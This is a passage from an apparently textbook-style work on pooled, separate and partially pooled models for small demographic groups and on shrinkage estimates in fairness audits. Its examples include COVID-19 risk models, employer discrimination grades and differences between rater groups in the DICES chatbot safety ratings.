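In the college example, the same rule turned records into results for everyone. If the rule differs between groups, an analyst can fit one model to everybody's data (complete pooling) or a separate model to each group's data (no pooling). A pooled model uses more data but may fit a small group badly, while a separate model for that group uses only its own members' data, and there is little of it.

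The arithmetic resembles the break-even rule for a group average. In an ordinary regression, estimating p coefficients from n people adds about pσ²/n to the mean squared error of the predictions, where σ² is the variance of outcomes around the true rule. With 15 coefficients and a standard deviation of 10 points, a group's own model adds about 1,500/n. If the pooled model typically misses the small group's true rule by 2 points, it adds 4 to the error, however many people from other groups the analyst includes. The two models are equally good for a group of about 375 people. A separate model would add 15 for a group of 100 and 1.5 for a group of 1,000, so the pooled model would be much better for the smaller group and worse for the larger one.

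### An experiment with three unequal groups

Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *To Pool or Not To Pool*, simulated this choice for three groups that made up 75, 20 and 5 percent of the data. They deliberately made the groups similar enough for pooling to help. The models predicted a yes-or-no outcome from 15 predictors, which all had the same true coefficient within a group: 0.3 in the largest, 0.1 in the middle one and 0.2 in the smallest. The researchers trained models on samples of up to 32,768 people, tested them on 20,000 new people from each group and averaged the results over seven runs.

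For both smaller groups, the pooled model had a lower error than the group's separate model at almost every sample size. The smallest group's separate model had the lower error only at the largest sample size, when that group had about 1,638 members.

Pooling helped because it limits overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its sample. A shared model has to predict reasonably well for the large groups, which rules out most combinations of coefficients. The small group's data can only influence the choice among the rest, so a few unusual members cannot change the model very much.

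Cousins and colleagues measured this narrowing in a simpler example with two predictors and groups of 6,500, 3,000 and 500. They used the Rademacher average, which is higher when some model in the permitted set can closely match random noise. Using the other groups' data as well reduced it from 0.183 to 0.135 for the smallest group and from 0.075 to 0.046 for the middle one. It hardly changed for the largest group, from 0.047 to 0.046, because the smaller groups' data ruled out few models that the largest group's own data had not already ruled out.

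Narrowing the set of models limits the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on new people, but it does not necessarily leave a good model for the small group. If every remaining model fits that group badly, both errors can be large even when the gap is tiny.

The point at which a group should leave the pool also depends on whose errors the pooled model minimizes. Cousins and colleagues considered one model that minimizes the average error, weighted by group size, and another that minimizes the error of the worst-predicted group. A rough calculation from their coefficients suggests that the size-weighted model would have coefficients of about 0.25. The smallest group, with a true value of 0.2, would then need more than 4,000 members before its own model predicted better. The worst-group model would have coefficients near 0.1, because the middle group's outcomes are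 the hardest to predict. The smallest group would then do better alone from roughly 1,250 members, which is closer to the crossover they observed. So a pooled model designed to protect the worst-predicted group can be less accurate for a different small group than the size-weighted model is.

### Who bears the estimation error

Sometimes separate models are not an option, for instance because the law restricts them. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* analyzes the case where two groups must share one linear model. The frontier is the set of models that cannot be made more accurate for either group, or more equal in accuracy, without getting worse in one of these respects. A planner chooses a model on the frontier by deciding how much weight to give each group's error. With limited data, the fitted model deviates from the chosen one, and the deviation can affect the two groups very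 differently.

Suppose one predictor has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and the true slopes are 10 in group A and 6 in group B. If the groups are weighted equally, the best shared slope is 8, which adds 4 to each group's mean squared error. If the analyst estimates 8.2 instead, the added error is 3.24 for group A and 4.84 for group B. Group A's error has fallen by 0.76 and group B's has risen by 0.84, but someone who checked only the overall error would see an increase of just 0.04.

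Another sample might give 7.8, which would help group B instead. If the estimate is right on average, these gains and losses cancel over many samples and leave a smaller lasting increase in prediction error. That increase is larger for the group whose characteristics vary more, because an error in the slope affects predictions most for people far from the average. If the predictor's standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2.5 in the other, the same slope error adds 6.25 times as much squared error to the more varied group's predictions.

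Simulations with 15 predictors showed the same pattern. When each sample had 30 people and the groups had those two standard deviations, estimation raised error more in the more varied group. When the samples had 50 and 30 people but the groups varied equally, estimation raised error by about the same amount in both.

These results lead to a rule for dividing a fixed sampling budget. If the analyst already knows how the predictors are distributed in each group, the number of people to sample from a group should be proportional to

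weight on the group's error × noise in its outcomes × spread of its predictors,

with noise and spread measured as standard deviations. (This is the simple case in which all the predictors are uncorrelated and equally spread within a group.) With equal weights, equal noise and spreads of 1 and 2.5, a budget of 700 people would be best split into 200 and 500. In a simulation of this case with different settings, the best share for one group was 71 percent, close to the 73 percent that the theory predicted.

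If the analyst must also estimate the distribution of the predictors from the sample, that adds another error. This error grows with the squared distance between the two groups' true coefficients and is smallest when the two samples are the same size. The more the coefficients differ, the more evenly the sample should be split between the groups. Even a planner who weights a 5 percent minority by its population share may therefore need to draw far more than 5 percent of the sample from it.

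A lender often has application forms from every applicant but repayment records for only a few borrowers. The best method then is to fit a separate regression for each group and combine the coefficients, using the forms to set each group's weight. The difference between the groups' coefficients then no longer adds to the estimation error. These sampling rules come from worst-case bounds for two groups and assume that every observation costs the same, so they are more useful for deciding which group to sample more heavily than for setting exact quotas.

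### Models that share some coefficients

An analyst who may use group-specific models can also choose partial pooling. Do, Nandi and colleagues (2021), in *A Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations*, fit a separate logistic regression for each group but estimate them together. They count each group's average fit equally, whatever its size, and add three penalties:

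- A similarity penalty on the absolute difference between two groups' coefficients for the same predictor. It can make some coefficients identical across groups and leave others different.
- A fairness penalty on differences between groups' average risk scores among people with the same outcome, meant to bring their rates of false alarms and missed cases closer together.
- A lasso penalty on the coefficients themselves, which removes weak predictors.

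Without the fairness penalty, a similarity penalty of zero would give separate models, and a large enough one would give a single pooled model. In simulations with 500 people in one group, 200 in the other and 100 predictors, Do and colleagues varied how many relevant predictors the groups shared. When the groups shared few, the joint model was about as accurate as a separate model for the small group and more accurate than a pooled one. When they shared nearly all, it matched the pooled model. The pooled model also became less accurate for the large group as the small one grew, because its fit became more of a compromise between the two groups.

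They then predicted deaths among 11,594 COVID-19 patients aged 50 or older at a New York hospital system, using 82 characteristics recorded before infection. The table shows the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The numbers of deaths are calculated from the published death rates.

| Age | Patients | Deaths | Separate | Pooled | Pooled with fairness penalty | Joint |
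|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–64 | 5,905 | 262 | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.852 |
| 65–74 | 2,946 | 329 | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.791 |
| 75–84 | 1,814 | 344 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.728 | 0.736 |
| 85 or older | 929 | 307 | 0.649 | 0.659 | 0.660 | 0.672 |

Both the joint model and the plain pooled model, which treated age group as just another predictor, beat separate models in every age group, so most of the improvement came from pooling. The joint model's clearest advantage over the pooled model was 0.013 for the oldest patients, and it did slightly worse than the pooled model for the youngest. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, since Do and colleagues tuned the joint model for accuracy within each age group and the pooled model for overall accuracy.

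Even the largest group gained from pooling. It had 5,905 patients, but only 262 of them died, fewer than in any other group. When an outcome is rare, the number of cases matters more than the number of people, and all four groups had few deaths for a model with 82 predictors.

The joint model also found patterns that a fully pooled model or separate models would miss. A higher body mass index predicted more deaths among patients under 75, but the association weakened and even reversed at older ages, which a single pooled coefficient would hide. Only about 35 patients aged 50 to 64 had dementia, and a separate model for that group found no significant association between dementia and death. In the joint model, the association was significant and about equally strong at every age. Much of the evidence for it in the youngest group must have come from older patients.

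### Separate models only where the group gains

Another compromise is to start with a pooled model and give a group its own only when that benefits the group. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) proposed the "cost of coupling" to measure how much error a shared model can add. Cousins and colleagues describe it as the largest difference, over all populations, between the total error of the best shared model and that of the best separate models. It is never negative, because the separate models could all be identical to the shared one. But it compares the best possible models, not models fitted to limited data, so it doesn't show whether a small group would do better with its own model. Dwork and colleagues therefore also developed ways to train a group's model partly on other groups' data.

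Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) added the conditions that most members of each group should prefer their own group's model to the pooled one and to any other group's model. These conditions are meant to ensure that a model that uses someone's sex or race is at least good for people of that sex or race.

This seems a reasonable minimum standard, especially in medicine, where a patient gains little from being treated identically but less accurately. It does not protect every individual, since a model can improve predictions for most of a group and worsen them for the rest. It can also create direct disparity. The gain also has to hold for new people, which is hard to establish for the groups that a pooled model is most likely to fit poorly.

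### Correcting the groups' shares of the data

A pooled model can also serve a small group badly because the training data contain too few of its members. Suppose a training sample of 1,000 people includes only 50 women, but women make up half of the people who will receive predictions. The usual correction, importance weighting, increases the weight on each woman until women account for half the total. Each woman would then count as much as 19 men, and the model could easily overfit to those 50 women.

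Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, apply shrinkage to the weights. They set a group's share of the total weight to

(1 − γ) × share in the target population + γ × share in the training data,

where γ is between 0 and 1. The best γ is higher when a group is small, because full weighting is then noisy, and when the groups follow similar rules, because the wrong shares then do little harm. With γ = 0.4, women in the example would carry 32 percent of the weight, and each woman would count as much as about nine men. In practice, the analyst tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out data weighted like the target population.

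In a simulation where the small group's share was 10 percent in training and 50 percent in the target, the best weight was about 30 percent. Full correction gave a slightly higher error than no correction.

Asiaee and Aryan use this method to question claims that fairness constraints improve accuracy. They trained models on the Adult census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. Women were 5 percent of the 1,000 training cases and half of the target population.

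| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 74.8% |
| Model with a statistical parity penalty | 76.2% |
| Ordinary model with shrunken weights | 77.5% |

The fairness penalty seemed to raise accuracy by 1.4 points compared with the ordinary model, but it lowered it by 1.3 points compared with the reweighted model. Their explanation is that the penalty partly corrected the sample by indirectly giving women more influence on the model, which reweighting does directly.

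The general warning is sound, but the 1.3-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the fairness penalty, because the last model used reweighted data and the penalized one did not. In another experiment, where women made up 10 percent of the training data, both models used shrunken weights, and the penalty lowered performance by 4.6 points, from 83.1 to 78.5 percent.

The accuracies in the table are also strangely low. About 30 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women in these data are high earners, so predicting that nobody is a high earner would be right more than 79 percent of the time in a population that is half women. This prediction would be more accurate than all three models and would satisfy statistical parity exactly. Asiaee and Aryan also report a test with the same training size and only 1 percent women, where the ordinary model scored 82.3 percent and the reweighted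 one 82.4. They do not explain why accuracy was so much higher there, or why reweighting made almost no difference. The reversal illustrates how a poor baseline can mislead, but its size is not reliable.

### Testing whether pooling helps a particular group

An analyst with data on several groups can test the choice directly:

1. **Set the target population.** Decide what share of future predictions each group will receive. If the training shares differ, choose shrunken weights before comparing models, so that no model gets credit merely for correcting the sample.
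2. **Reserve test data from every group.** Keep these people out of all fitting and tuning. For a rare outcome, count cases as well as people.
3. **Fit three kinds of model.** Fit a pooled model, a separate model for the group, and a joint model that penalizes differences between coefficients. Tune all three by the same criterion, preferably accuracy within the group in question.
4. **Compare them on the same people.** For each group, calculate the difference in error and its margin of uncertainty. If exactly one of two models is right for 10 percent of people, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points with 400 test cases, so a gap of less than about 3 points could be chance.
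5. **Compare average predictions with average outcomes.** A pooled model can have the lower error and still understate a real difference between the groups.
6. **Estimate what more data would do.** Refit the group's own model on a quarter, half and all of its training data, and plot the error.
7. **Confirm the choice.** Picking the best of several models makes the winner look better than it is, so check it on people who played no part in the comparison.

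The sixth step uses a finding from *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) that a group's error usually falls along a curve of the form δ + α/n^β as its sample size n grows. Here δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose the fitted curve for a group's own model is 0.20 + 1/√n. It predicts an error rate of 30 percent with 100 members and 25 percent with 400. If the pooled model's error rate for the group stays at 23.5 percent, the group's own model should become more accurate than the pooled one at about 800 members. Chen and colleagues caution that δ is often hard to estimate, so a forecast far beyond the available sample is little more than a guess.

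They also divide a group's error into three parts with different remedies. Bias arises when the model cannot fit the group's pattern, and a separate or more flexible model may reduce it. Variance arises because the model depends on the sample used to fit it, and pooling or more data should reduce it. Noise is the variation the available predictors cannot explain. If noise is the main reason for a group's high error, neither pooling nor separation will reduce that error much, and the analyst needs to measure something new about the group's members.

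For the smallest groups, the test may be too imprecise to detect a real difference. With 50 test cases instead of 400, the standard error in the fourth step rises to about 4.5 points, so only a gap of about 9 points or more could be distinguished from chance. The analyst then has to rely on prior knowledge of how similar the groups' rules are likely to be. A joint model is usually the safest default, because it allows the group to differ without estimating every coefficient from its few members alone.

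## Measuring discrimination with shrunken estimates

To find out whether an AI system makes more mistakes for some groups than for others, an auditor has to estimate its error rate in each group. Suppose the system errs for 20 percent of people in each of 32 groups, and the auditor tests 25 people from each. Each group's raw rate has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the highest and lowest raw rates will typically be about 33 points apart even though the true rates are equal.

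Shrinkage removes most of this false spread, but it can also hide a real gap. If groups' true rates typically lie 5 points from the average, R is 0.28 for a group of 25. A group with a true error rate of 35 percent would then get an estimate of about 24 percent on average.

Auditors often leave small groups out or merge them. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) describes an earlier audit of a COVID-19 risk model at a health system in the American Midwest. The auditors had to put all patients who were neither white nor Black into a single group, which included both Asian and American Indian patients. The combined error rate could therefore hide a high rate for one and a low rate for the other.

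### A hierarchical model of an algorithm's decisions

*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) fitted a hierarchical model to algorithms' decisions about people in different groups. The model is essentially the additive one from the German reading data, with the log odds of a decision in place of a test score.

Differential fairness is the largest difference between any two groups in the logarithm of an outcome's probability. Noise inflates estimates of this measure because the measure depends on the most extreme groups. An estimate calculated from raw sample rates is infinite if an outcome never occurs in one group's sample but does occur in another's.

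Foulds and colleagues estimated the measure from 1 percent of a dataset and compared the result with estimates from the full data. On the Adult census data, the raw estimate was off by 2.1 on average, about an eightfold error in the ratio between two groups' probabilities. The hierarchical model was off by 0.34, or a factor of about 1.4. On data from COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the average error was 0.54 for the raw estimate and 0.39 for the hierarchical model. A Bayesian logistic regression that allowed no group deviations did better, with an error of 0.21. The full-data benchmark was a median of several models' estimates, so these tests measure the methods' stability rather than how close they come to the true value.

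### Structured regression

The hierarchical model works with yes-or-no decisions. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for any performance measure that has an unbiased raw estimate. Its main example is a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Four racial or ethnic categories, four age bands and two genders make 32 groups. In a sample of 5,000, eight of these groups have fewer than 10 people, including Hispanic women aged 80 or over, of whom there are six.

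The method treats each group's raw rate as one observation in a regression. The predicted rate is an intercept plus terms for the group's race, age and gender, a term for its exact combination of the three, and terms for characteristics such as its average number of recent hospital visits. A lasso chooses the coefficients that minimize

sum over groups of (raw rate − predicted rate)²/v + λ × sum of the absolute coefficients.

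The estimates range from no pooling to complete pooling, depending on λ. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which tests how well the estimates at each value of λ predict data left out of the fitting.

Weighting each group by 1/v, where v is its sampling variance, gives a group of 600 people a hundred times the weight of a group of six. This assumes v = σ²/n, where n is the group's size and a single σ² is estimated from all the groups. Estimating v separately for each group would fail in tiny groups. If the model made no errors for a group of six, the estimated variance would be zero and the regression would treat that group's error rate as known exactly.

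Suppose a group's raw rate lies a distance d from what the other terms predict. The usual formula would multiply d by R. The lasso instead chooses the group's own term b to minimize (d − b)²n/σ² + λ|b|. The resulting b is d moved toward zero by λσ²/(2n), or exactly zero if d is smaller than that.

For example, with a rate near 20 percent, so that σ² is 0.16, and λ set to 25, a group of 250 loses 0.8 points of its deviation and a group of 25 loses 8. A group of six loses 33 points, so its own term is zero unless its raw rate is more than 33 points from the prediction. When that term is zero, the group's estimate comes entirely from the shared terms, which its few members influence only slightly.

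### How much accuracy improved

Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, drew 20 samples of 5,000 and estimated six performance measures in each. Structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes were much more accurate than the raw rates, particularly in groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to be best for those small groups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better for larger ones. An earlier Bayesian method, which models the AI system's scores instead of its error rates, was less accurate than all three.

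The three shrinkage methods differed little, so Herlihy and colleagues recommend theirs mainly because it can include other characteristics and comes with a procedure for confidence intervals. These intervals were up to 20 percent narrower than those for the raw rates and contained the true value about as often as they should. However, that success rate is an average across all groups, so it could hide poor coverage for an unusual small group.

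They also applied the method to word error rates from five commercial speech recognition systems, using data that Koenecke and colleagues published in 2020. The systems made the most errors for Black men and the fewest for white women. Shrinkage moved both groups' estimates toward the average, so the estimated error rate for Black men was lower than their raw rate.

The amount of shrinkage depended on whether clips or speakers counted as observations. The data contain 4,282 audio clips but only 105 speakers, and clips from one speaker are likely to have similar error rates. When Herlihy and colleagues averaged each speaker's clips first, the confidence intervals widened considerably and the estimates moved further toward the average. An auditor who treats the clips as independent will underestimate v and shrink the estimates too little.

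### Testing simpler explanations

The same regression can test whether a simple pattern accounts for the gaps. An auditor fits the model with and without some extra terms, then checks whether those terms improve the fit by more than chance would. Both versions are fitted without a penalty and leave out the terms for each exact combination, because those terms would fit every raw rate perfectly.

In the diabetes data, race, age and gender improved the predictions of three measures even after accounting for clinical history: how often the model referred patients to extra care, how often it wrongly referred them, and its overall accuracy. Clinical history therefore did not fully explain those differences. (A full explanation would not have made them fair, since patients' hospital visits may reflect unequal access to care.)

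The tests found no differences between groups in the false negative rate, which is the share of readmitted patients whom the model failed to refer. Herlihy and colleagues call this result inconclusive because the confidence intervals were very wide. This rate is based on fewer people than the other rates because it counts only readmitted patients.

In the speech data, treating clips as independent produced strong evidence that race and gender interact (p below 0.001). With the data averaged by speaker, separate effects of race and gender, along with clip length, were enough without an interaction.

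The tests can also show a pattern that does not exist. In one simulation, a group's rate depended only on its average number of diagnoses, yet the test showed a highly significant interaction between age and race. Such a test is safer for choosing what to investigate than for deciding what caused a gap.

### Working backward from a group's share of the errors

Wastvedt and colleagues borrow information differently. They rewrite a group's false negative rate as

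overall false negative rate × (group's share of missed cases ÷ group's share of all cases).

If a model misses 20 percent of all cases, and a group accounts for 2 percent of cases but 3 percent of missed ones, then by Bayes' rule the model misses 30 percent of the group's cases. The rule adds no information by itself, but estimating the two shares with models fitted to everyone's data does. Health records from people who never received a risk score can also help estimate how group membership relates to other characteristics.

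In simulations with as few as 100 people in total, the new estimates varied less than the old ones and could always be calculated, even when the old ones could not. The outside records added little unless group membership was hard to predict.

The method assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the risk of falling ill without treatment does not depend on group membership. In simulations, Wastvedt and colleagues found their method robust to violations of this assumption. Still, if members of a small group fall ill more often than their recorded characteristics predict, the estimate will tend to miss the model's errors that result from this difference.

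### Shrinking the correction

Once an audit finds a gap, someone has to decide how much of it to correct. In *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) apply shrinkage to this correction. They study models that predict how much each person will respond to a treatment, and estimate a group's bias as the difference between the average prediction for that group and the group's effect measured in a randomized experiment. Subtracting the full estimate from the predictions would be right on average, but in a small group the estimate may be mostly noise.

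They therefore subtract only a share of it. If the true bias is b and its estimate has standard error s, the share that minimizes the mean squared error is

b²/(b² + s²).

Suppose the model overstates the effect by 4 points in each of two groups. If the standard error is 1 point in the larger group, the correction removes 94 percent of the bias on average. If it is 4 points in the smaller group, the correction removes half. Compared with a full correction, this halves the smaller group's mean squared error, from 16 to 8, but leaves an average bias of 2 points.

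In practice b is unknown, so the share has to come from the noisy estimate. If a group had no bias but its estimate happened to be one standard error from zero, it would get a correction of about half a standard error.

Persson and colleagues tested the method on an experiment at the travel website Booking.com with 18.5 million user sessions in each arm. The treatment was a free benefit for people who completed a hotel booking, and the groups were countries. The original model understated how much the effect varied between countries. In standard deviations of the measured effects, its bias was between −1 and +1 for the five largest countries but ranged from about −2 to more than +4 for the smallest. Full correction reduced the largest overestimate to just above one standard deviation but made the largest underestimate worse by almost one. The shrunken corrections reduced the overestimate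 by a similar amount without making the underestimate worse.

The company left out countries with fewer than 10,000 observations, so the test provides no evidence about very small groups. The formula would make little or no correction for these groups unless the bias was very large, so they would mostly keep the original model's errors.

### Penalizing only the gaps that the data support

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a fairness penalty for training that acts mainly on statistically significant gaps. For audits, it proposes a companion measure called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of a gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. A 15-point gap counts as 5 points if its interval runs from 5 to 25, and as zero if its interval runs from −3 to 33. Like the lasso, the measure shrinks estimates by subtraction, and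 it subtracts more for smaller groups.

The penalty prevents a model from losing accuracy by correcting noise. An audit of a German credit dataset with about 31 groups found almost no significant gaps. There, a strong penalty without the significance threshold raised the model's log loss, a measure of prediction error, from about 0.53 to 0.69, roughly what a model gets by giving everyone a 50 percent chance. With the threshold, the loss hardly changed. On the Adult data, the new penalty halved the average significant excess with a log loss of 0.383, compared with 0.411 for an ordinary penalty.

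Real gaps in small groups often fail to reach statistical significance. In a simulation, the model correctly identified 85 percent of positive cases in the main group but 70 percent in some smaller groups. The gap was significant in about 9 percent of runs when a small group had five positive cases, 52 percent when it had 30, and 95 percent when it had 120.

Even so, the smallest groups did not necessarily do worse under the new penalty than under an ordinary one. In groups with about six positive cases, an ordinary penalty reduced the average gap by 9 points in the training data but by only 4 in new data. At a similar log loss, the new penalty reduced it by 10 points in the training data and 7 in new data. Part of this advantage may come from a small component of the new penalty that applies to every gap, significant or not. Both models had also become much less accurate overall, with log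 loss rising from 0.36 to about 0.47.

Significant excess is a risky headline figure for an audit because testing fewer people widens the confidence intervals and lowers the score. A company could therefore appear fairer by collecting less data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing the raw gaps, their confidence intervals, the group sizes and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. It also recommends describing a group without a significant gap as unresolved. If there is reason to suspect harm in a group too small to test, it recommends examining how the system reaches its decisions.

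### Grading 97 employers

Auditors of employers have the same problem. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) uses an experiment that sent up to 1,000 fictitious job applications to each of 108 large US companies, about 84,000 in total. The applications came in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. Overall, employers contacted applicants with Black names 7 percent less often, and the gap varied widely between companies.

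The estimate for each company was noisy, so ranking them from 1 to 97 would have produced many mistakes. Kline and colleagues instead gave the companies grades, which allow ties. Their scoring rule gives a quarter of a point for ranking two companies correctly, subtracts a point for ranking them the wrong way round, and gives zero for a tie. If p is the probability that the ranking of two companies is correct, its expected score is p/4 − (1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 80 percent.

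Applying this rule to each pair separately can produce contradictions. Suppose three companies have estimated gaps of 2, 1 and 0, each with an uncertainty of 1. The probability that the first is worse than the third is 92 percent, but the probability for each neighboring pair is only 76 percent. The first would tie with the second and the second with the third, yet the first would rank below the third. Kline and colleagues therefore choose all the grades together to maximize the total expected score without contradictions.

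| | Ignoring industry | Using industry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grades | 3 | 4 |
| Variation in gaps explained | 19% | 47% |
| Expected rank correlation with true gaps | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Companies with the worst grade | 2 | 5 |

The preferred version uses industry. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants an estimated 22 percent more often than Black applicants, while the 11 with the best grade had very small gaps.

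They expect this version to rank 5.2 percent of all pairs in the wrong order. The total includes tied pairs, which cannot be wrong. The rank correlation is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, so about 37 percent of pairs should be correct and 58 percent tied. Among pairs with different grades, about 12 percent are therefore likely to be in the wrong order. This figure is more relevant to a job seeker comparing two companies with different grades.

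Industry explains about half of the variation in the gaps, so using it makes the grades more informative. But it is also unfair to the companies, because two with identical results in the experiment can get different grades because their competitors behaved differently. Kelley's formula creates the same direct disparity between job applicants.

### Reporting the size of a gap

Kline and colleagues published each company's grade with an estimated gap and a range of uncertainty. An audit of an AI system could also give the probability that a group's gap exceeds a size chosen in advance. The example below assumes an average error rate of 20 percent and true group rates that typically differ from it by 5 percentage points. The probabilities are approximate, especially for the group of six.

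| People tested | Errors | Raw rate | Shrunken rate | Chance true rate is above 25% | Chance true rate is above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 22.6% | 31% | 6% |
| 25 | 9 | 36% | 24.5% | 45% | 10% |
| 400 | 104 | 26% | 25.2% | 54% | Less than 1% |

The groups of 25 and 400 have almost the same shrunken rate, but only the group of 25 could plausibly have a gap of more than 10 points. Subtracting one group's shrunken rate from another's would give a reasonable best guess of the gap between the groups, but it would hide this difference in uncertainty.

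Foulds and colleagues reported results for COMPAS in a similar way. Under all their models, its differential fairness was probably above 0.22, which corresponds to one group receiving favorable outcomes at 80 percent of another's rate. US regulators treat a lower ratio as evidence of discrimination. Foulds and colleagues' most reliable model also estimated that COMPAS increased the disparity already present in reoffending by about 0.5, with a 50 percent chance that the increase was between 0.35 and 0.65.

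These probabilities depend on how much the analyst thinks groups differ. If true rates typically lie 10 points from the average instead of 5, the chance that the group of six has a true rate above 30 percent rises from 6 percent to about 42 percent, while the chance for the group of 400 stays below 2 percent. An honest report would show the results under several assumptions and give the raw counts, so readers can see how little evidence a small group provides.

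Probabilities also help an auditor estimate how many groups have a large gap. Suppose there are 32 groups with 25 people tested in each, and true rates again typically lie 5 points from the average. About 10 groups will have true rates more than 5 points away. Counting the raw rates that far away would suggest 19 groups. Counting shrunken rates would suggest only 2, because they vary less than the true rates. Adding up each group's probability of being more than 5 points away gives about 10.

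Another solution is to adjust the shrunken estimates so that they vary as much as the true values probably do. The statistician Thomas Louis proposed such constrained estimates in 1984, and Malay Ghosh generalized them in 1992. With equally large groups, the adjustment amounts to replacing R with its square root. In the example, this raises the weight from 0.28 to 0.53, so a raw rate of 36 percent becomes 28.5 percent instead of 24.5. The mean squared error rises from 18 to about 24, still far below the raw rates' 64.

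Constrained estimates suit a chart or a count of groups, but they are less accurate for any single group. They also work less well when group sizes differ, because the general version multiplies every estimate's distance from the average by the same factor. If half the groups had 25 people and half had 1,600, the estimates would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points for the small groups and about 6.2 for the large ones. Both should be 5, so the small groups would still look too similar to each other.

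### Who pays for each mistake

A missed gap mostly harms the members of the group. If a hospital's model fails to refer sick patients from one group and the audit doesn't detect it, those patients keep missing out on care. Much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the company that built or uses the system, through damage to its reputation and unnecessary work. But a false alarm can also harm users, as when a penalty on noisy gaps makes predictions worse for everyone, or when a full correction for a small country makes its estimate less accurate.

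An auditor can weigh the harm from each kind of error when choosing how much evidence to require. If missing a gap is c times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act when the probability of a gap is above 1/(1 + c). With c = 4, the cutoff is 20 percent, and all three groups in the table have a higher probability than that of a gap of more than 5 points. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed gap (c = 1/4), the cutoff is 80 percent, and none of the groups exceeds it.

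The right cutoff also depends on the action. Publicly accusing a company of discrimination may require a cutoff of 80 percent, but testing more people from a group does little harm if the alarm is false. For the group of six, a 31 percent chance of a gap that size is enough reason to collect more data.

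## Chatbot safety ratings from people of different backgrounds

An audit compares an AI system's decisions with a recorded outcome, such as whether a patient returned to the hospital. No such record shows whether a chatbot's reply was harmful, so developers ask people to rate it. They use the ratings to measure how often a chatbot gives unsafe replies. They also use people's choices between replies to train a reward model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to give replies that the reward model scores highly.

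Developers usually merge raters' preferences before training. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), the standard approach is to take a majority vote or aggregate the raters' rankings. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likens this to assuming a single user with the population's average preferences. Merging preferences this way is complete pooling, and when groups disagree, the largest group's view tends to become the label.

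In one conversation, a user says they are searching for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Seventy percent of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. At these rates, about 43 percent of a pool with four White raters for every Black rater would have called it unsafe, so a majority vote would not have flagged it.

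*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) notes that most rating tasks use only three to five people per conversation. At the rates above, three White raters would have a 30 percent chance of reaching a majority for "unsafe", and three Black raters would have a 78 percent chance.

Partial pooling could keep some of the difference between the groups. If groups' true rates typically lie 10 points from the overall 59 percent, R is about 0.5 for groups of this size, and the estimates would be 64 percent for Black raters and 47 percent for White raters. The gap would be halved, but the majorities in the two groups would still disagree. With only three raters from each group, R would be about 0.1 and the gap would almost disappear.

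### The DICES ratings

The lynching example comes from DICES, a public dataset that Aroyo and colleagues designed to preserve such disagreements. In its conversations, people try to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters answered 16 to 24 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations.

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analyzed about 101,000 ratings of 1,340 conversations. They counted a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if the rater answered "unsafe" to any question about it. The 252 raters lived in the United States or India and included 134 women and 117 men. Of the raters, 48 were White, 46 South Asian, 36 Latino, 30 Black, 24 East Asian, 11 multiracial and 10 Indigenous, and 44 did not report their race.

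The researchers had already excluded 31 people as unreliable. One warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often, which someone with a sincere minority view could also do. The researchers checked each flagged person's answers by hand before excluding anyone.

They compared three kinds of hierarchical model:

- The simplest contained only an effect for each rater and each conversation.
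- The additive model also included separate effects of race, gender, age and education.
- The intersectional model added interactions between race and gender, age and education.

The intersectional model predicted ratings only slightly better than the additive one, but it showed differences that the additive model's separate effects did not. The table gives the chance of an "unsafe" rating, calculated from the intersectional model's coefficients, when a typical college-educated rater of average age judges a typical conversation from the first phase of data collection.

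| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 13% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| South Asian | 13% | 34% |

The evidence that the gender gap differs from the gap among White raters is stronger for East Asian raters than for South Asian raters, for whom the 95 percent interval includes zero difference. Homan and colleagues report that East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, but that figure reflects only the interaction term. Younger raters were also stricter. Among White men, the coefficients imply a 17 percent chance of rating a conversation unsafe for Generation Z and a 6 percent chance for Generation X and older.

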